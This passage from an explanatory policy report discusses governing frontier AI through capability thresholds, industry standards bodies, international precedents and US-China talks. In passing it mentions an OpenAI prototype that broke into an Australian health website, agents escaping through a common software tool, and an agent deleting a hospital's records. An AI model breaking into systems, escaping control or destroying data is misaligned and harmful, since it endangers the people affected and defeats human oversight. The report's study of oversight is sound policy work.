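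OpenAI proposed a more general measure on 30 November. The company wants to set industry-wide thresholds using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. In People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company calls perplexity the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ.

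Perplexity, unlike an exam score, has no ceiling of 100 per cent. But every developer would have to use the same text and count words in the same way, and a model would score misleadingly well on a text it had been trained on. A good score also cannot show whether a model can explain how to make a virus more infectious. Perplexity might help to decide when closer tests are needed, but it could hardly replace them.

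Someone must also have the power to move the line. The planned Standards Authority would set its own line, and Google would let either the industry body or the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the capability test. Thomas would have the supervisor set the line and the body only advise, because existing members would gain from drawing it to suit themselves. This is the safest of the three approaches. A supervisor could also combine the measures, using a crude line based on computing or revenue to decide who must report and submit to testing, and measured capability to decide which safeguards they need.

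### How soon open-weight models cross the same line

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For hacking alone, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks, but only matched a nearly seven-month-old one on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

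These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The real gap may be wider, because *How far behind are open models* found it almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. By any of these estimates, a capability that only a few closed models have in January will probably be free to download within the year.

A threshold that rises with the frontier, so that it always covers the best few models, would release a dangerous capability from the rules just as open-weight developers reached it. The threshold should stay where the danger starts until defences improve. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk does not cover open-weight models. AISI treats the months by which open-weight models lag behind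 closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. Strict safeguards on the members' own closed models would still be useful, but mainly because they give defenders that time.

### How long a standard takes

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Typical standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | About 3 years |
| European standards for high-risk AI, requested in May 2023 | Due in April 2025; most unfinished at the end of that year |
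| NERC standards for solar, wind and battery plants, ordered in October 2023 | 3 years allowed for the full set |
| NERC physical security standard, ordered in March 2014 | Under 3 months to draft, 19 months until it took effect |
| EU code of practice for AI models | A little over 9 months of drafting |

The highest score on Epoch's index rose at least six times between 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, or about once every six weeks. Many of these increases were smaller than the margin of error, so a standard would need attention less often than that, and how long a benchmark stays useful is a better guide to how often.

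GPQA is a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When it was published in November 2023, experts answered 65 per cent correctly and GPT-4 answered 39 per cent. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored human experts on a selected part of it. Suppose a committee had started work in November 2023 on a rule requiring extra safeguards for any model that beat the experts on GPQA. At ISO's usual pace it would have finished in November 2026, more than two years after o1. At the pace of the EU code it would have finished just in time. More recently, Epoch AI found that the best score on its test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

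The quicker processes in the table had a firm deadline, and in the EU's case a small group of appointed experts drafted the text. ISO and the European bodies look for consensus among national delegations, which takes longer but gives more people a reason to accept the result. The companies that signed the White House accord are moving faster still, with minimum standards for their internal controls due four months after signing, because each company writes its own standards and doesn't have to negotiate them.

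The SEC can take 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule, although the Cato Institute describes FINRA as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry.

### Keeping the rules current

Some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. A duty to report a stolen model within five days could make sense for decades, whereas a pass mark on GPQA lasted ten months. A body can put the lasting duties in its rules, with full consultation and approval, and keep the named tests in an annex that it can change quickly.

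A body can also write rules that state an outcome, for instance that a model must not substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. New models do not make such a rule obsolete. But a developer cannot know in advance what evidence will satisfy the examiners, and if the examiners punish the developer for falling short, they are in effect setting the standard after the fact. Publishing examples of acceptable evidence would help, as long as developers could still use better evidence.

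Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model is soon out of date. Google similarly wants annual audits that first check whether a company follows its own safety framework and later test its models. OpenAI released five numbered successors to GPT-5 between November 2025 and April 2026, so an annual audit would reach most models after their release. To cover the time between audits, Google would have developers attest to their own compliance before releasing each materially new model. The chemical industry's experience with certified management systems is a reason not to rely on procedures alone.

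Expiry dates force a body to review its rules. If a test lapses after 12 months unless the members renew it, nobody has to campaign to remove a useless one. But members who dislike a good rule then only have to wait for it to lapse. In the United States, the 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats had broad support, but it expired at the end of September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. A safer version would keep the old rule in force until the supervisor approved a replacement or decided that none was needed. Companies would still be somewhat unsure what they must do next year.

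For sudden dangers, a body could adopt an emergency rule first and hear objections later, though a company may lose sales before anyone listens to it. The US workplace safety agency can do this when workers face grave danger, but it must replace the emergency standard with a permanent one within six months. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the agency's emergency rule on Covid vaccination and testing at large employers, so judges will not necessarily defer to a claim of urgency. If competitors sit on the body's board, this power should belong to the supervisor, like the power to order an urgent removal.

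If tests changed every quarter, a developer that began training in January would not know which test its model must pass in June, and nobody could tell whether a better result in the second quarter meant a safer model or an easier test. AISI keeps results comparable by retaining 70 older tasks in a set that has grown to 96. A body could do the same, and could judge each model by the tests in force on the day the developer submits it. The supervisor would have to act faster than the SEC does, because even a 45-day approval would take up half the quarter. It might approve in advance the method for choosing tests and keep the power to suspend a particular test, though a court might ask whether that was real supervision.

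Secret tests are harder to train for. Open models trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that public scores overstate some models' abilities, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* notes that its data are imperfect, and that outside hosting services may have inflated the gap by running the open models badly. Secrecy is also less fair to a developer that fails, because it cannot check the questions for mistakes. An independent reviewer could check them instead, and the body could publish old tests once it stopped using them. Keeping the current tests secret would be difficult, because engineers on loan from members might help to write them, and a developer that runs a test on its own computers can record the questions. Nguyen and colleagues also expect a body with early access to every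 frontier model to become a prime target for spies.

None of this helps if the rules begin only at release. Under Hassabis's plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, but the OpenAI model that broke into the Australian health website was a prototype. Thomas's rules would therefore cover models that only a company's own staff can use, and Nguyen and colleagues want guaranteed access to them. Such models have no release date from which to set a deadline. A body could require review when a model first gets access to the internet or to the company's own code, but a 30-day wait at that point would hold up research, and developers would have to let examiners see their most valuable secrets all year round. Continuous monitoring with a short list of forbidden uses would delay developers less but give examiners more discretion over what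 counts as a breach.

### Can a standard come too early?

Some critics think the greater danger is setting a standard before anyone knows what works. Companies design their products to pass it, auditors earn their living from it, and a firm with a better method has to pay for both that and the official one. In the early 2000s the National Institute of Standards and Technology published advice, based on little evidence, that encouraged organisations to require complicated passwords and regular password changes. Researchers later found that people forced to change a password tend to make a small, predictable alteration to the old one. The institute reversed its advice in 2017, but many employers kept requiring regular changes. A binding rule might have been even harder to remove than this guidance.

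Nguyen and colleagues share the worry about AI tests. They write that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models, and that results often come without any statement of how uncertain they are. They still want to build the body now and have it say openly that its early findings are provisional. This is reasonable if the consequences are provisional too. A doubtful test result can justify more testing or closer monitoring, but it is weak grounds for expelling a company.

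The objection is much weaker against duties to report accidents, protect models from theft and let examiners in. Those duties produce the evidence needed for good tests, so if developers postpone them until the science has matured, they will slow that science down.

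## Can developers in different countries be brought under one body?

A compulsory body needs a state to enforce its rules, and no state governs all the frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are subject to American law, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are subject to Chinese law. Mistral is based in Paris, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. Congress could make the American companies join a body like FINRA, but it could not make DeepSeek join or send inspectors to its offices in Hangzhou.

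Governments usually deal with foreign producers at the border. Toyota cannot legally sell Americans a car that breaks American safety standards, wherever it built the car. The same approach can work for a closed model, which runs on servers the developer controls. If the US government orders American cloud companies to stop offering the model, the developer loses customers.

This works badly for open-weight models, which users can run themselves. The developer may earn nothing from American users, so a ban costs it little. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the models hardest to stop at the border often come from companies American law cannot reach. In July Demis Hassabis warned that open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led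 global AI watchdog*.

Other industries have had to agree safety rules across borders, sometimes between hostile countries.

### Nuclear operators on both sides of the Cold War

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 damaged the nuclear business even in countries with no Soviet reactors. In May 1989 operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant is now a member. Like INPO, WANO sends engineers from other operators to review plants confidentially. Its original regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, organise most of this work.

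WANO cannot fine an operator or close a reactor, and no international regulator can do so for it. It held its first review in Hungary in 1992 and took until 2009 to review every plant at least once. TEPCO was a member when a tsunami wrecked reactors at its Fukushima plant in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could survive such a wave. After the accident, WANO widened its reviews and made them more frequent. Emergency shutdowns have become rarer around the world, but WANO's contribution to this is as hard to measure as INPO's.

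The most useful lesson for AI from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is that rivals can share a body if it keeps to a narrow subject. Russia's operator remained a member after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. WANO's visits to members' plants would be much harder to copy, because a Chinese engineer inside OpenAI could learn how to build a competing model, whereas a Russian engineer learned nothing at an American plant that would help Russia sell electricity to Americans.

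### Ship inspectors whom owners can replace

A classification society is a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships and inspects them. London insurers started the first in 1760 to find out which ships were worth insuring. A ship without a certificate from a reputable society has trouble finding insurance or cargo, and port authorities are more likely to inspect and detain it. Many governments also let the societies carry out legally required inspections.

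Leading ship classification societies formed the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968 to agree common minimum rules. Its 12 members, which include the American Bureau of Shipping and the China Classification Society, certify more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo tonnage.

But shipowners choose and pay their inspectors, so an owner facing an expensive repair can look for a more lenient society. The tanker *Erika* moved from a French society to an Italian one in 1998 and broke in two off Brittany the next year. French courts later convicted the Italian society over the pollution. IACS now makes a ship's old society pass its records to the new one, which must check that overdue repairs are complete before accepting the ship. Owners can still use a society outside IACS, and many owners of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil have done so.

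The world lost more than 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and has recently lost fewer than 30 a year, according to the insurer Allianz. Better navigation and tougher port inspections account for part of the fall.

Cloud companies, insurers and large customers could act as gatekeepers for AI by refusing any model that lacked a certificate. A developer that changed evaluators could also be required to give its earlier results to the new one. But the location of the body's headquarters would matter, because the host country's sanctions could affect who can be a member. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which has its office in London, expelled its Russian member in March 2022 after Britain imposed shipping sanctions on Russia.

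### Bank supervisors who agree and then go home

In June 1974 the German bank Herstatt failed in the middle of its currency trades, and foreign banks lost money on trades they had already paid for. Central bank governors from the main Western economies responded by creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, including China since 2009. The members are central banks and supervisors, and commercial banks have no seats. The committee decides by consensus, and its decisions have legal force only where states write them into their own rules.

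The size of the American and British markets helped to start international agreement on bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. In 1987 the two countries agreed a common capital rule and threatened to apply it to foreign banks operating in their markets. Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee joined a wider agreement the next year. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

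The Committee's rules did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, partly because they treated many mortgage securities as safe. States also apply the rules unevenly. In 2014 the Committee's reviewers graded the European Union's version "materially non-compliant", but they could not make the EU change it. Britain will wait until 2027 to apply most of a package agreed in 2017.

Under this arrangement, AI regulators could compare methods without any company seeing a rival's model. Other countries could also use a published grade to judge how far to trust a national regulator. But the arrangement needs national supervisors with real powers, and the United States does not yet have one for frontier AI.

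### DNA makers and their cheaper rivals

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, so a terrorist could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences, check their customers and keep records. One founder, GenScript, has its main laboratories in Nanjing. The consortium has claimed that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

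A company outside the consortium can skip the checks and charge less. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 1 per cent to a $500 order but 10 per cent to a $50 one, so the temptation to skip it grows as DNA gets cheaper. Membership does not guarantee good screening. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them.

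DNA synthesis is the closest of the four precedents to AI, since a few high-technology companies in rival countries sell a product that only a few buyers would make dangerous. Large buyers can encourage screening by buying only from companies that screen their orders. In 2024 the US government set out such a condition for federally funded researchers, though it ordered a revision the following year. Governments and big companies could similarly refuse to buy from AI developers outside a safety body. This would have less effect on open-weight models, which users can run themselves, much as a laboratory with a desktop machine can print its own DNA.

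### Four ways to include Chinese developers

| Route | Could Chinese firms join? | Could they see sensitive tests? | Could they vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on access to the US market | No, but models offered there must comply | No | No |
| Mutual recognition | They would belong to China's own system | Only tests run in China | Only if China's system gave companies a vote |
| Altman's US-led forum | Perhaps, if China accepted its rules | Probably not | No voting rule reported |
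| Company-level body | Yes, if both governments allowed it | Not cyber or biological tests | Yes, on shared rules |

Tying market access to safety tests would depend least on Chinese consent. Hassabis wants rules for all frontier models, "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". Under his plan, as Axios describes it, developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

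In Thomas's more detailed account, the law would stop cloud companies and resellers from offering a closed foreign model until the industry body had certified the American version. The company deploying an open-weight model would be responsible for it, because the developer has no incentive to comply. The supervisor would test models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test. Businesses could deploy only registered models and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards or increased dangerous capabilities.

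Foreign developers would have no vote on these rules. Thomas argues that foreigners could not get the security clearances needed for cyber and biological tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese firm vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. He notes that foreign companies already list on American stock exchanges under rules they did not help write. But a stock exchange benefits when more companies list, whereas the American developers on an AI body's board would gain if a foreign model failed. The supervisor should therefore review any refusal of a foreign model, even if it leaves other cases to the body.

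Thomas concedes that a determined user will get round any block. He expects his rules to cover business use better than private use, and says businesses account for most of the volume and much of the risk. His argument is reasonable for accidents, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records, but less reassuring for deliberate attacks, because criminals will ignore the registry.

### Mutual recognition

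If every large market copied this approach, a developer could face separate tests in Washington, Brussels, London and Canberra. Four 30-day tests in a row would take 120 days. Running them at the same time would be faster but require four teams of scarce experts. Google therefore favours reciprocity, in which each country would test its own firms' models and accept other countries' approvals. Thomas calls this the durable solution.

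Countries that accept each other's approvals avoid duplicate testing but lose a second check. Suppose American testers miss one dangerous model in ten and another country's testers miss three in ten. If both countries tested every model and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss a dangerous model only 3 per cent of the time. If each accepted the other's approvals, 30 per cent of the dangerous models from the second country would enter both markets. A government may also be less strict with a national champion, and developers could move to the most lenient country, as shipowners did.

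Aviation regulators accept much of one another's work in certifying new aircraft, but keep the right to do their own reviews. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, China grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did. The European regulator did its own review and let the MAX fly again about two months after the Americans did. An AI agreement would need to give each country a similar right to reopen another country's approval.

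The United States and China seem unlikely to recognise each other's approvals soon. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Chinese approval would be of little use to them, while American officials would have to trust a Chinese test of a model that Americans might download. The United States, Britain and the EU are better candidates for mutual recognition. Unlike China, they already belong to an international network of government AI testing bodies, which was founded in 2024 and has run joint tests.

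### Altman's international forum

Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers to start with an international body. In a Financial Times article, which ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026) quotes at length, he proposed a US-led forum with government representatives and independent technical experts. It would set safety standards, assess the risks of AI and oversee the developers. Countries and companies that took part and complied would get access to the most advanced models. Companies in member countries would need regular certification to keep that access, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (2026), a Greek account of the article.

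Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the proposal with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Altman had at a summit in New Delhi in February. Most countries without nuclear weapons have accepted IAEA inspections under a treaty that also promises them help with peaceful nuclear technology. This arrangement has lasted for decades, but it works best with countries that value the technology more than the bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

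Access to American models is a real incentive for countries without a frontier developer, but a weak one for China, which has its own, and for anyone content with a free model a few months behind. June's export controls on Anthropic's models might also make countries doubt that access would last. ECO notes the tension between sharing AI widely and putting Washington in charge of it. In New Delhi, Altman had warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. OpenAI would also benefit commercially from a forum that made member countries depend on American models.

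OpenAI has kept pressing for American leadership. A new appeal, reported on 21 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*), included standards for self-improving AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Two days later, Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

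### A body of companies

A body of companies could admit Chinese developers without a treaty, as WANO admitted Soviet operators. There is some common ground, since Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and 17 Chinese companies have made broadly similar promises at home.

The companies would still need their governments' permission. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies named. The listing need not rule out a joint standard. After the department listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, American firms were unsure whether they could sit on standards committees with it, and in 2020 the department changed its rules to let them share certain technology on those committees. It could also change them to allow the sharing of AI incident reports.

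Such a body could give every member a vote on how to report an escaped agent or secure a model against theft, while national testers kept the cyber and biological tests to themselves. It would do little to verify what a member did in private. But an American developer would lose very little by warning a Chinese one that a common software tool lets agents escape, and the warning would be useful.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

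The US and Chinese governments have also started with warnings. At their summit in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The announcement did not settle when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

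Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents are serious enough to share. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Without a domestic duty to report, the US government could learn of an incident as late as the Australian government learned of the break-in at its health website.

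In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That is closer to a common standard, but exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to use them. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

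Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had told a panel after the September summit that its limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

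### Twenty-one countries and the G20

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its supporters include 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

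The statement calls for companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and for governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports. It also calls for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. Its signatories govern few of the frontier developers, but some signatories are large markets for those developers. If the signatories agreed on one test and made it a condition of sale, they would have some of the influence that the United States and Britain used over bank capital in 1987.

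The US government opposes new international institutions for AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that it planned to ask the G20, a group of large economies, not to create any. The G20 cannot compel its members, but national governments often cite its agreed wording.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in 2027. At the UN in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026)). He recalled that after the 2008 financial crisis, small G20 working groups agreed principles that each country then applied itself (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). This approach is essentially the Basel method.

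On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: humans stay in control of AI, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI benefits the public. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. The compact itself will not come before the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026).

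Britain has expertise to offer. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that its AI institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. But the government is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so it will ask others to adopt duties that it has not yet imposed at home. A Greek summary of Politico's reporting, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. The National reports that Britain wants a regulatory "coalition of the willing", which could begin without the two most important countries, the United States and China.

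### Do one-country rules hand the lead to others?

Opponents of national rules say that a country that restrains its developers will lose the lead to one that doesn't. Bessent said in November that American companies needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If the most careful country falls behind, it may also lose its influence over others' standards.

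How much a testing delay reduces a country's lead depends on how long the delay is and whether it applies to public release or internal use. Suppose the United States leads by four to seven months, roughly the gap between the best closed and open-weight models. A 30-day test before public release need not reduce this lead at all, because the developer could keep using the model to build the next one. But if a developer had to wait 30 days before using each new model in its own research, and built three generations a year, it could lose up to three months a year. At that rate, a rival that never waited would close a four-month gap in 16 months and a seven-month gap in 28. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers would have other work to do while they waited.

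Supporters of national rules reply that a country can make foreign developers follow the same rules as domestic ones if they want to sell there, so only sales abroad are at risk. China also regulates its own developers, although its rules concentrate on content. Some safety rules even protect a lead, because securing a model against theft also keeps it from foreign rivals. Access to chips probably affects the race more than a month of testing does. Bessent thinks China's own chip technology is "probably many years behind", though he said this while defending his government's export policy.

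The opponents' argument is therefore weak against incident reports, security rules and short tests before release, but much stronger against a long pause that only one country observes. A six-month pause would use up most or all of the assumed lead, and a government that wanted one would need a way to check that its rivals had stopped too.
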